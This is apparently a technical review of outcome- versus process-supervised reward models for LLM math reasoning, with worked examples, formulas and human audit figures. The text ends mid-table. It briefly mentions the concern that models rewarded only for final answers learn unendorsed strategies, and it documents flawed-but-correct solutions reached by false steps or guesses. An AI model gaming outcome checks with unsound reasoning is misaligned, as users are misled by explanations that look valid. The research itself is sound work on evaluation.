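# Benchmarks that require step-wise reward signals: why final-answer accuracy cannot separate outcome from process supervision

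## Outcome rewards, process rewards and how they are compared

Large language models usually solve a multi-step problem by writing out their working before they give the answer. Outcome supervision rewards a model for a correct final answer, while process supervision rewards it for each correct reasoning step. Process supervision costs far more when people have to read and label the steps. Researchers still disagree about whether the extra labels help, and much of their evidence comes from counting correct final answers.

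A baker fills 8 bags with 6 rolls each, sells 20 rolls and divides the rest equally among 4 friends. How many rolls does each friend get?

- Solution A: 8 × 6 = 48 rolls. 48 − 20 = 28 rolls left. 28 ÷ 4 = 7. Each friend gets 7.
- Solution B: 8 × 6 = 46 rolls. 46 − 20 = 28 rolls left. 28 ÷ 4 = 7. Each friend gets 7.

Solution B's count is two rolls too low after its first line and correct again after its second. A grader who checks only the final answer gives both solutions full marks. B is a flawed-but-correct solution, meaning that its final answer is correct but at least one step is wrong.

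Real models write such solutions. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, print one from a model they had rewarded only for final answers. In the problem, a man changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day, and the model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It reached the right answer, 12, using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". The researchers chose this solution as a bad example, so it doesn't show how often such solutions occur.

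Developers care about a model's reasoning steps because people use them. A pupil learns from the steps, and checking only the answer will not catch a bad explanation that ends in the right number. Safety researchers worry that a model rewarded only for results may learn strategies that score well but that nobody would endorse if they read them. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue for this reason in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that rewarding endorsed steps is safer than using outcomes as a proxy for good behaviour.

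### Reward models and selection

Formatting mostly determines what counts as a step. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits solutions at blank lines, while Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line. A step label marks a step as correct, incorrect or, in some schemes, neutral. Lightman and colleagues used "neutral" for ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor suggestion.

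Schemes differ in how they label the steps after a mistake. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first major mistake and marked that step and everything after it incorrect. By that rule, all four lines of solution B are incorrect, including 28 ÷ 4 = 7, which is correct arithmetic. Judging each line by itself would mark only the first two incorrect. Lee and colleagues define the outcome label as the label of the last step, and they also adopt the common assumption that no step after an error is correct. Solution B cannot satisfy both, since its last line gives the right answer but follows an error. This conflict does no harm in their training, which uses steps only up to the first error, but their notation cannot represent a solution that contains an error and still reaches the right answer.

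An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a whole solution one score, r. Developers sample many solutions and label each one y = 1 if its final answer matches the reference and y = 0 otherwise. They then train the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)], which pushes r towards 1 for right answers and towards 0 for wrong ones. Solution B is therefore labelled 1 and treated as a good example. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) acknowledge such mislabelled cases in *Math-Shepherd* but accept them because earlier ORMs worked well anyway.

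*VersaPRM* (2025) defines a process reward model (PRM) as a function that takes a solution of k steps and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each step. Training applies the same loss at each step, with the step label in place of y. Lightman's team stopped labelling at the first error, partly to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of label carry the same information about a sound solution, but step labels also locate the mistake when the answer is wrong. Solution B fits neither case, because its answer is labelled correct but at least one of its steps is labelled incorrect.

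Instead of training a reward model, developers can also prompt a general model, called a judge model, to score solutions or steps. Judge models also produce training labels for PRMs. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, for example, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used one to check the steps of 860,000 solutions.

The usual way to test any of these scorers is best-of-N selection. A language model writes a pool of N candidate solutions to a question, the reward model scores them, and the final answer is taken from the highest-scoring one. N was 8 for Zhang's team, 256 for Wang's and up to 1,860 for Lightman's. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses a weighted variant, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. This variant would add together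 the scores of solutions A and B, which both answer 7, without having to choose between them.

A PRM scores each step of a solution, but choosing between solutions requires a single score for each, so an aggregation rule must combine the step scores. Suppose a PRM scores the steps of solution A as 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85, and those of solution B as 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95.

| Aggregation rule | Formula | Solution A | Solution B |
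|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Minimum | min(p₁, p₂, …, pₖ) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Last step | pₖ | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The mean, product and minimum rules select solution A, while the last-step rule selects solution B. Final-answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer matches the reference answer, is the same under all four rules.

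Lightman's team read the product of the step scores as the probability that every step is correct. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) defends using the minimum score on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof. The product penalises length, so ten steps at 0.95 each come to 0.60, while four weaker steps at 0.90 each come to 0.66. The geometric mean, which is the k-th root of the product for k steps, removes that penalty. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), a study of PRMs for models that read images as well as text, the geometric mean gave the best or nearly the best results of five rules in best-of-8 selection.

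### Training signal and scoring granularity

"ORM versus PRM" can refer to two distinctions. The first is whether the reward model was trained on labels for outcomes or for steps. The second is whether its test-time score is based on the last step alone or on all of them. Every combination exists. For example, Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a model on final answers and then used its score after each step to guide the search for a solution.

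| Training labels | Score from the last step only | Scores from every step |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | The ORM of Lightman and colleagues | The search model of Yu and colleagues |
| Step labels | The PRM of Snell and colleagues | The PRMs of Lightman and colleagues (product) and Wang and colleagues (minimum) |

Lightman et al.'s ORM and PRM differ in both their training labels and how they score solutions. The ORM was trained on outcomes and takes its score from the final token, while the PRM was trained on step labels and multiplies its step scores across the whole solution. Snell et al. come closer to isolating the effect of training. They used only the PRM's last-step score, so that it judged a solution by a single number at the end, as the ORM does, and the PRM still consistently beat their ORM. That result is evidence about training labels, though their step labels came from an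 automatic method that itself relies on final answers.

Other studies vary only the scoring. In ViLBench, a benchmark of questions about images, "ORM" means a judge model's score for the last step. Comparing this score with the same judge's scores for all steps can show that the earlier scores carry useful information. Because the judge wasn't trained on either step labels or outcome labels for the comparison, the results can't show which kind of label trains a better reward model.

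### Correct steps and promising steps

Step scores can also differ in meaning. Strictly speaking, a PRM scores whether a step is correct, while a value model predicts whether the solution will reach the correct answer. After the second line of solution B, "28 rolls left", a PRM should give a low score because the subtraction is wrong, but a value model should give a high one because the solution is now almost certain to reach the correct answer, 7.

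Yu and colleagues prove that outcome supervision, applied to partial solutions, produces a value model. Their training copies the final-answer label back to every step. Suppose n sampled solutions share the same opening lines, and let yᵢ be 1 if the i-th ends in the right answer and 0 if not. The score v for those lines is chosen to minimise (v − y₁)² + … + (v − yₙ)². Setting the derivative to zero gives v = (y₁ + … + yₙ) / n, which is the share of those solutions that end in the right answer, whether or not the opening lines are true.

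Monte Carlo labels apply the same forward-looking quantity to process supervision. To label steps without paying annotators, Wang and colleagues defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A second model, the completer, continues the solution from that step several times (eight in their experiments). The soft label is the fraction of completions that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any completion reaches it and 0 otherwise.

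The method mislabels steps in the baker's problem. Suppose eight completions start from B's first line, "46 rolls". Seven carry the error through to 6.5 rolls per friend, and one redoes the multiplication and gets 7. The soft label is 1/8, but the hard label is 1, which marks a false line as correct. From "28 rolls left", all eight completions reach 7, so even the soft label is 1. The method can also make the opposite error, giving a correct step in a hard problem a 0 when the completer is too weak to finish from there.

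Requiring more successes before a step counts as correct would catch B's first line but not its second. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and performance fell as the threshold rose. They also compared PRMs trained on different labels using ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a maths solution or report that there is none. The F1 score balances accuracy on solutions with an error against accuracy on solutions without one. Monte Carlo labels on 860,000 solutions gave an average F1 of 40.1, a judge model's labels on the same solutions gave 46.5, and human labels on about 264,000 samples gave 56.5. The human-labelled data contained different solutions, so the comparison between judge and Monte Carlo labels is cleaner. Monte Carlo labels did worse there too, but by a smaller margin.

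The distinction also affects the choice of aggregation rule. If the scores are probabilities that individual steps are correct, a product or a minimum makes sense. If they are forecasts of the final result, the last score already takes the whole solution into account, and multiplying the scores counts much the same forecast repeatedly. Consistent with this reasoning, Zhang's team found that last-step scoring did clearly better for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, while product or minimum did better for those trained on human or judge labels. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reports a similar split.

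No rule for combining step scores is best in every study, so the result of a comparison that reports only one may partly reflect that choice. Lightman's best-of-1,860 accuracy was 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and Lee's team found only marginal differences among all four rules. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that the product and minimum did poorly with model-generated step labels, while rules that favour high scores, even the maximum, did much better. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, however, the maximum performed badly.

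A rule that covers all steps, such as scoring a solution by its lowest step score, can also end up measuring the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that for four publicly available PRMs, the lowest score in more than 40% of best-of-8 candidates fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer. For those solutions, the minimum rule gives the same score as last-step scoring.

### What the comparisons run on

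The simplest evaluation set is a suite of questions scored by the final answer. Two suites recur throughout this literature. GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test questions, and MATH is a harder collection from high-school competitions. Researchers can train the solver itself under each kind of reward and count its right answers on a suite. Wang's team did this with reinforcement learning, in which a model changes its behaviour to earn more reward. They rewarded the model after every step in one version and only at the end in the other.

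When every reward model chooses among candidate solutions from the same source, differences in accuracy come from the choosing rather than from the solver. The candidate pool also limits how much a reward model can gain. In Zhang's pools of eight, majority voting was right on an average of 66.2% of questions across seven benchmarks, and at least one candidate was right on 74.7%, so a reward model could beat voting by at most 8.5 percentage points. This method still measures final-answer accuracy. Uesato's team used the same measure and found outcome and process supervision about equal on GSM8K, while Lightman's team found process supervision clearly better on MATH.

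A and B get different scores only on sets of solutions with step labels. ProcessBench scores a model on finding the first error in a solution. Lightman's team released PRM800K, about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, chiefly as training data. Step labels can also be used to grade the solver. Uesato and colleagues took 200 problems that each model had answered correctly, had people read the steps, and reported the share of solutions with at least one mistake.

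## What a final-answer score leaves undetermined

Call a solution's reasoning sound if none of its steps is wrong. Write A for "the final answer is right" and R for "the reasoning is sound". Final-answer accuracy, a, is then the sum of two shares:

a = P(A, R) + P(A, not R)

Final-answer accuracy is the sum of P(A, R), the share of questions with a right answer and sound reasoning, and P(A, not R), the share with a right answer but flawed reasoning. Checking only the answers gives this sum but not its two parts, so if accuracy is *a*, P(A, R) could be anywhere from 0 to *a*.

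Suppose selectors X and Y each choose one solution to each of 100 questions, and both get 80 answers right. If 30 of X's correct answers and 5 of Y's come from flawed reasoning, X has chosen sound solutions to 50 questions and Y to 75, despite their equal accuracy. Accuracy and soundness can even rank the selectors in opposite orders. With three more right answers, all soundly reasoned, X would lead by 3 points on accuracy and still trail by 22 on soundness.

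An accuracy gap does carry information about soundness if flawed-but-correct solutions are rare enough. If each selector picks such solutions on at most a share f of the questions, the leader's advantage in sound solutions is at least the accuracy gap minus f. A 3-point lead in accuracy therefore guarantees at least a 1-point lead in soundness when f is 2 points, but when f is 10 points the leader could be 7 points behind. Finding f requires someone to read the steps, and in the human audits that did so, f varied a lot with problem difficulty.

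Zhang and colleagues also used the PRMs they had compared on ProcessBench for best-of-8 selection on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (average) | First-error F1 (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, their own data | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, their own data | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The accuracies span 1.6 points, while the F1 scores span almost 28. In the last three rows, ranking the models by accuracy gives the reverse of ranking them by F1. The contrast is even wider for the largest models. A 72-billion-parameter ORM reached 68.9% in best-of-8 selection and a PRM of the same size reached 69.3%, but their F1 scores were 38.9 and 78.3. This is only indirect evidence about P(A, R), because nobody graded the solutions the models selected, but it shows that models with almost the same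 best-of-N accuracy can differ greatly in how well they find errors.

Finding errors can even cost a selector accuracy. Return to the baker's 28 remaining rolls and suppose that the pool contains only solution B, which reaches 7 through two false lines, and a new solution C:

- Solution C: 8 × 6 = 48 rolls. 48 − 20 = 28 rolls left. 28 ÷ 4 = 6. Each friend gets 6.

If every line from the first mistake onwards counts as incorrect, B has no correct lines out of four and C has two. A PRM that reproduced those labels perfectly and averaged them would choose C, even though C's final answer is wrong and a scorer that judged only the answer would correctly choose B. Zhang's team make the same point about real PRMs, noting that a good one may give low scores to solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps, and so do worse in best-of-N selection.

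### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions add to P(A, not R), because a model can land on the right option without working anything out. Suppose that a model reasons its way to the answer on a share s of the questions and picks at random among k options on the rest. It guesses on a share 1 − s and is right on one in k of those, so

a = s + (1 − s)/k

With s = 0.6 and k = 4, accuracy is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. One right answer in seven is a guess.

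Guessing also shrinks the differences in accuracy between models. When s rises by 4 points, accuracy rises by only 3, because the model would have guessed a quarter of those additional questions correctly anyway. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy would rise by 2 points.

Solving the formula for s gives s = (ka − 1)/(k − 1), which estimates s from accuracy only if the guesses are random. With four options, a model that can rule out two will guess right half the time, and one that falls for a tempting wrong option will guess right less than a quarter of the time. The formula also ignores mistakes that cancel out, as in solution B, so even a good estimate of s can overstate the share of sound solutions.

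Correct guesses also get into candidate pools. If a model makes eight independent guesses at a four-option question, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. The real figure will usually be lower because samples from one model tend to repeat each other. Even so, a pool can contain a right answer for a selector to find without containing any sound reasoning.

In Zhang and colleagues' pools, the gap between majority voting and an ideal selector was 1.4 points on GSM8K, 4.9 on MATH and 16.7 on MMLU STEM, the science and mathematics part of a four-option exam. Lucky guesses may account for some of the MMLU STEM gap, but they can't fully explain wide gaps, because the gap was also 15.2 points on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems without answer options.

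### When best-of-N accuracy can separate two selectors

*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) measures selection primarily by best-of-N accuracy and takes a higher value to mean that the verifier, the model that does the selecting, is better at finding the correct solution. The formula compares the selected answer with the reference answer, so "correct solution" can only mean one with the right answer.

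Two selectors that choose from the same pools of candidate answers can score differently only on questions whose pool contains both right and wrong answers. When the candidates are all right or all wrong, every choice gets the same score.

Questions that a model almost never solves can make up much of a test set. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves MATH problems on an average of 27% of its attempts. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The measured rate is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. At ordinary pool sizes, about a third of that test set is therefore little use for comparing any two selectors.

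Even when a pool contains both right and wrong answers, the selectors may both pick a right answer or both pick a wrong one. Only discordant questions, where one selector is right and the other wrong, contribute to the accuracy gap. Let b be the number of questions that only selector X gets right and c the number that only selector Y gets right. Over n questions, the gap is (b − c)/n.

To find its standard error, score each question +1 if only X is right, −1 if only Y is right and 0 otherwise. The gap is the mean of these scores. Their variance is (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)², and dividing by n and taking the square root gives

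standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With n = 600, b = 48 and c = 30, the gap is 18/600, or 3.0 points. The standard error is √(78 − 0.54)/600, or about 1.5 points, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.1 to 5.9 points, which excludes zero. An exact test of 48 wins against 30 gives a p-value of about 0.054, so whether the gap is significant at the 5% level depends on the method.

Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions would raise the standard error to about 2.6 points if both were near 70%. Iyengar uses paired significance tests for every headline comparison, and others who compare selectors on shared pools could do the same.

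Detecting a small gap requires a large test set, even with pairing. In the worked example, 13% of the questions are discordant. At that rate, a test would need about 4 × 0.13/0.01² = 5,200 questions for a 1-point gap to reach two standard errors, roughly four times the size of GSM8K's test set. Selectors that make the same mistakes will produce even fewer discordant questions. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH, fooled at least six of eight judge models.

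Even a statistically significant gap measures only how often the final answers are right, so some of X's 48 wins may be flawed solutions that reach the correct answer. The comparison also discards every pool in which all the answers are right, even though the candidate solutions may differ in soundness, as solutions A and B do.

### False positives, false negatives and larger pools

A larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a right answer, but it also gives the selector more chances to accept a wrong one. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a simple selector that accepts or rejects each candidate, then picks at random from those it accepted, or from the whole pool if it rejected them all.

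Let p be the share of candidates that are right. The false-positive rate α is the chance of accepting a wrong candidate, and the false-negative rate β is the chance of rejecting a right one. The selector then accepts a share

q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

of all candidates. Its precision, meaning the share of accepted candidates that are right, is p(1 − β)/q. With N candidates, the chance of picking a right one is

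[1 − (1 − q)ᴺ] × p(1 − β)/q + (1 − q)ᴺ × pβ/(1 − q)

The second term covers the case where the selector rejects everything, and it shrinks quickly toward zero as N grows. Accuracy therefore approaches the selector's precision.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude from this that, with no false negatives, false positives limit accuracy to at most p/(p + (1 − p)α), however many candidates are sampled. They also conclude that, with no false positives, accuracy approaches 100% as N grows, whatever the false-negative rate, as long as the selector accepts some right candidates. They infer that a larger N "fully compensates for false negatives" and that developers should concentrate on reducing false positives.

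That inference fails once the selector accepts any wrong candidates at all. The formula gives these accuracies for p = 0.3 and α = 0.2:

| False-negative rate β | Accuracy at N = 8 | Accuracy at N = 64 | Ceiling (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Going from 8 candidates to 64 recovers almost nothing of what the false negatives cost. Rewriting the precision shows why:

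precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × α/(1 − β))

The ceiling depends on the ratio α/(1 − β). If α is zero, the ratio is zero whatever β is. Otherwise, rejecting more correct candidates raises the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. If both rates start at 0.2, raising β to 0.5 lowers the ceiling as much as raising α to 0.32. Iyengar derives the same ceiling for a selector that submits no answer when it accepts no candidate.

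Agrawal and colleagues measured error rates far from α = 0. On PRMBench, a benchmark with labels on individual steps, their baseline PRM accepted 69.3% of wrong steps (false positives) and rejected 4.3% of correct ones (false negatives). PRISM, their training method, cut the false-positive rate to 47.1% but raised the false-negative rate to 12.7%.

These are per-step rates, but they can stand in for whole-solution rates as a rough illustration. With p = 0.3, the ceiling would rise from 0.37 to 0.44, or to 0.47 if the false-negative rate had not changed. On these numbers, PRISM's trade-off is worthwhile, but the extra false negatives remove about a quarter of the gain it would otherwise have brought. PRISM's best-of-N experiments also use weighted selection, so the theorem doesn't describe them exactly.

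The solver matters as well as the selector. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) argues that, in general, how far selection falls short depends on both what the generator can produce and the verifier's trade-off between true and false positives. In the example above, the selectors with β at 0.2 and 0.5 differ by 11 points in the long run when 30% of candidates are right, but by only 1.6 points when 90% are right. A weak result on a strong solver's pools may only mean that the selectors had few wrong answers to avoid.

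Iyengar proves that when a selector picks the top-scoring candidate instead of accepting or rejecting each one, its accuracy approaches the precision at the very top of the score range. Suppose that 1% of a solver's candidates are wrong but get the highest possible score. Such a candidate turns up in 8% of pools of 8 and in 92% of pools of 256, so the same reward model would look good when tested on the smaller pools and terrible on the larger ones.

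All these formulas depend on what counts as a "right" candidate, and Agrawal and colleagues refer only to a true label. If that label is based on the final answer, rejecting a solution that reaches the correct answer through flawed reasoning is a false negative, whereas if it is based on the soundness of the reasoning, accepting that solution is a false positive.

Suppose that 20% of candidates are sound, 10% are flawed-but-correct and 70% have wrong answers. A lenient and a strict selector both accept 80% of the sound candidates and 20% of those with wrong answers. The lenient one also accepts 80% of the flawed-but-correct solutions, and the strict one only 20%. With a large pool, they end up as follows:

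| Selector | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 63% | 42% |
| Strict | 56% | 50% |

The strict selector is better at telling sound reasoning from unsound, and it loses by 7 points on accuracy.

### The theoretical case for outcome supervision

Final-answer accuracy might also fail to separate outcome from process supervision because the two differ little. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from steps. They suggest that any gap in experiments probably comes from the algorithms people use.

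The setting is reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, where the goal is to learn a policy, a rule for choosing the next step. A solution has H steps, each of which earns a reward. The learner receives every step's reward under process supervision but only their sum under outcome supervision. With only the sums, it can still fit a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the step rewards add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. The learner can then use those fitted rewards with any algorithm designed for process supervision.

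The theorem limits the error this introduces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every policy, up to a constant factor:

|estimated value − true value| ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / D)

A policy's value is its expected total reward. D is the number of solutions in the dataset, and M is the number of reward functions the learner considers. C is a coverage coefficient. It is the largest ratio, across all states and steps, of how often the evaluated policy takes a step in a state to how often the policy that produced the data does.

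The theorem assumes that the solutions are independent samples from one policy, that the true reward function is among the M candidates, and that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards. The bound is also useful only if C is reasonably small.

The advance is that C compares the probabilities of individual steps. Earlier arguments compared the probabilities of whole solutions, and those ratios can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, a problem might have ten steps with two options each, and a state that records only which step comes next. If the data came from random choices and the new policy always takes the first option, it takes each individual step twice as often as the data did, but it produces its one complete solution 1,024 times as often. Jia and colleagues show that a bound can depend on the factor of 2 instead of the 1,024, although this adds extra powers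 of H. Under their bound, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data.

Language models fit this setting poorly. When a model writes text, its state is everything written so far, so the last state contains the whole solution. In discussing a method that learns from preferences, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the step-level coefficient then essentially becomes the solution-level one. The exponential saving largely disappears. They also leave online learning, in which the model keeps generating new data as it trains, to future work.

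Assuming that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards also causes problems. If each correct line of the baker's problem earns 1/4, solution B earns 1/2, but its final-answer label is 1. Putting the entire reward on the final line makes the sum match the label, but the "process reward" is then just the outcome reward, and it gives "8 × 6 = 46" the same reward as "8 × 6 = 48".

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem is about total reward and doesn't guarantee that the reward of each step can be recovered. Adding 0.1 to the reward of every possible first step and subtracting 0.1 from the reward of every possible second step would leave all the totals unchanged. A learner could therefore value every policy correctly and still be wrong about the rewards of individual steps.

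The theorem concerns how much data a learner needs to find a policy with high total reward, not whether an evaluation can detect a difference in reasoning. If the reward is a correct final answer, the theorem gives a reason to expect similar accuracy from outcome and process supervision once there is enough data. Two models with similar accuracy can still differ in how often their reasoning is sound, as selectors X and Y did. Even if someone proved that step labels speed up learning, accuracy still wouldn't measure how often the reasoning is sound.

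The same paper also shows that the two goals can diverge widely. The advantage of a step is the expected outcome after taking it minus the expected outcome before it. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards leads to the same best policy as the original reward. Using the expected outcome itself, which is closer to what Monte Carlo labels estimate, can lead to a worse policy.

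But the advantage can reward false steps. In the earlier illustration with solution B, one in eight completions reached 7 after "46 rolls", and all eight did after "28 rolls left". The false subtraction therefore has an advantage of 7/8, which suits the aim of reaching 7 but not the aim of rewarding true statements. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), another theoretical treatment, also compares the two kinds of supervision by how well the learner can tell whether a chain reaches the right answer. By that criterion, accepting solution B is not a verifier error.

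A model can learn about individual steps from outcome labels under a stronger assumption. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) assume that a solution is correct if and only if every step in it is correct. After each step, their model estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. It then combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution, giving the highest estimates the most weight. They train the model on whether the final answer was right.

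They prove that the true step labels are the unique best fit if the weighting is concentrated enough on the highest estimates. The proof also requires that correct openings don't appear too much more often in failed solutions than in successful ones. Solution B breaks the main assumption, since its final-answer label marks "46 rolls" as free of errors. The researchers list such cases among their method's limitations.

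One of their experiments removed that problem by labeling each whole solution according to whether human step labels showed an error in it, instead of by its final answer. A solution that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning therefore no longer counted as correct. A model trained only on these whole-solution labels performed nearly as well as one trained on every step label.

For their main experiments, they trained on final answers and had to decide how strongly to favour the highest estimates. They could not tell from held-out final answers which setting was best at locating errors, so they chose it using the MATH portion of ProcessBench, where people had marked the first wrong step.

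## Human audits of solutions with correct answers

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians look for the first wrong step in 3,400 solutions written by language models. The mathematicians found a wrong step in 521 of the 1,700 solutions that ended in the right answer.

### How ProcessBench works

The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level benchmarks, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. Because the models placed paragraph breaks inconsistently, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct re-split each solution into logically complete steps, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed. They then sampled 200 solutions with correct final answers and 200 with incorrect ones for GSM8K, and 500 of each for each of the other three sets.

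The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had passed an entrance test. They still hesitated over problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the team gave them reference solutions but told them to check every step. Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth read it. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of the five annotators gave the same verdict. Among the rest, the first three annotators had agreed on 95.9% of the fully correct GSM8K solutions but on only 47.8% of the erroneous Omni-MATH ones.

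Tested models have the same task as the annotators. In one test case, the solver must find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208° but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so the right response is the number of that step. Errors include bad calculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts, as well as missing justifications that affect whether the solution is valid.

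Let e be the share of erroneous solutions for which the model names exactly the right step, and c the share of fully correct solutions for which it reports no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ec / (e + c)

A model that always outputs "no error" has c = 100% and e = 0%, so its F1 is 0, while the simple average of c and e is 50%. One of the PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels came close to this on Omni-MATH, with e = 4.0%, c = 95.0% and an F1 of 7.7.

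A high F1 doesn't prove that a model can detect flawed-but-correct solutions, because most erroneous solutions also have wrong answers. Suppose a model finds the first error in every solution with a wrong answer and reports no error whenever the answer is right. It would miss all 521 flawed-but-correct solutions and still average an F1 of about 89 over the four sets. Testing whether a reward model can detect errors when the final answer is correct requires scoring those 521 solutions separately, as Zhang and colleagues did.

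### Error rates and problem difficulty

| Problem set | Right answers audited | With a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Multiplying the share of correct-answer solutions that have flawed reasoning by a selector's accuracy gives a rough value for f, the share of all questions on which the selector picks such a solution. With 80% accuracy on MATH, f would be about 15 points, so a 3-point lead in accuracy would not guarantee a lead in sound solutions. With 95% accuracy on GSM8K, f would be about 3 points.

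Longer solutions explain little of the rise. GSM8K solutions with correct answers average about five steps, so a 3.5% rate corresponds to roughly a 0.7% chance of an error at each step. The same chance per step would give a rate below 6% over the roughly eight steps of an Omni-MATH solution.

A better explanation is that sound solutions become rarer as problems get harder, while lucky ones don't. If 5% of attempts reach the right answer by a flawed route and 90% by a sound one, about 5% of the right answers are flawed. If only 10% of attempts are sound and 5% are still lucky, a third of the right answers are flawed. Some competition problems also have answers that are much easier to guess than to justify. A model asked to find all functions with some property may try a simple one, check that it works for n = 1, and give it as the only solution. Zheng and colleagues document the rise but don't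 test what causes it, so both explanations are conjectures.

These rates are also not population estimates. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong answers doesn't by itself distort the error rate among the right ones, but the mix of solvers affects it. The team balanced that mix to avoid relying too heavily on the weakest or strongest models, and left some weaker models out of the two hardest sets. The discarded solutions matter more. If the 30% discard rate applied to the right answers on Omni-MATH, the 500 audited solutions came from a pool of about 714. The true error rate could then be anywhere from 36%, if every discarded solution was sound, to 66%, if every one was flawed. Annotators disagreed more often about erroneous solutions, which suggests that the published rate is, if anything, too low.

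Zheng and colleagues also broke the rates down by solver. No solver was much worse than the rest, and every solver did worse on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues, from the same Qwen team at Alibaba, later audited a single solver, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. They sampled eight responses to each question from the same four problem sets, picked at random from those with right answers, and checked the steps by hand. A substantial share contained errors, and the share again grew with difficulty. Because this audit covered only one solver, a changing mix of models can't explain the trend.

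### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

The solvers in ProcessBench date from 2024 or earlier, before most developers trained models to reason at length. The largest audit of later models is in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen judges graded 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. All the judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it.

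For part of the corpus, the researchers used 112 problems from four answer-based competitions held in 2025. They kept only solutions with the right final answer, rerunning a model when its answer was wrong, and the judges then graded the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. Also requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by only 8% but lowered o3's by almost 30%, and o3 gave correct proofs for 59.5% of its answers. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 59.5% covers all of o3's answers or only the right ones, so between 30% and 40% of its right answers had faulty proofs.

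Grading errors could account for much of Gemini's 8%. Two judges graded about a tenth of the whole corpus independently and agreed 90.4% of the time, from which Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that a single judge errs on about 5% of proofs. Suppose judges make mistakes at that rate in both directions. If t is the true share of faulty proofs, the share they report is

0.95t + 0.05(1 − t)

Setting this to 8% gives a t of only about 3%. The same correction barely changes o3's figure, so the gap between the two models is real even if Gemini's exact rate is uncertain.

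In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four reasoning models on 32 questions chosen to expose the problem. A small model that they had trained only on final answers had answered each question correctly at least once, but never with sound reasoning. The table is based on the assumption that their reported rates are shares of correct answers.

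| Model | Right answers (of 32) | Flawed | Right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 19 |
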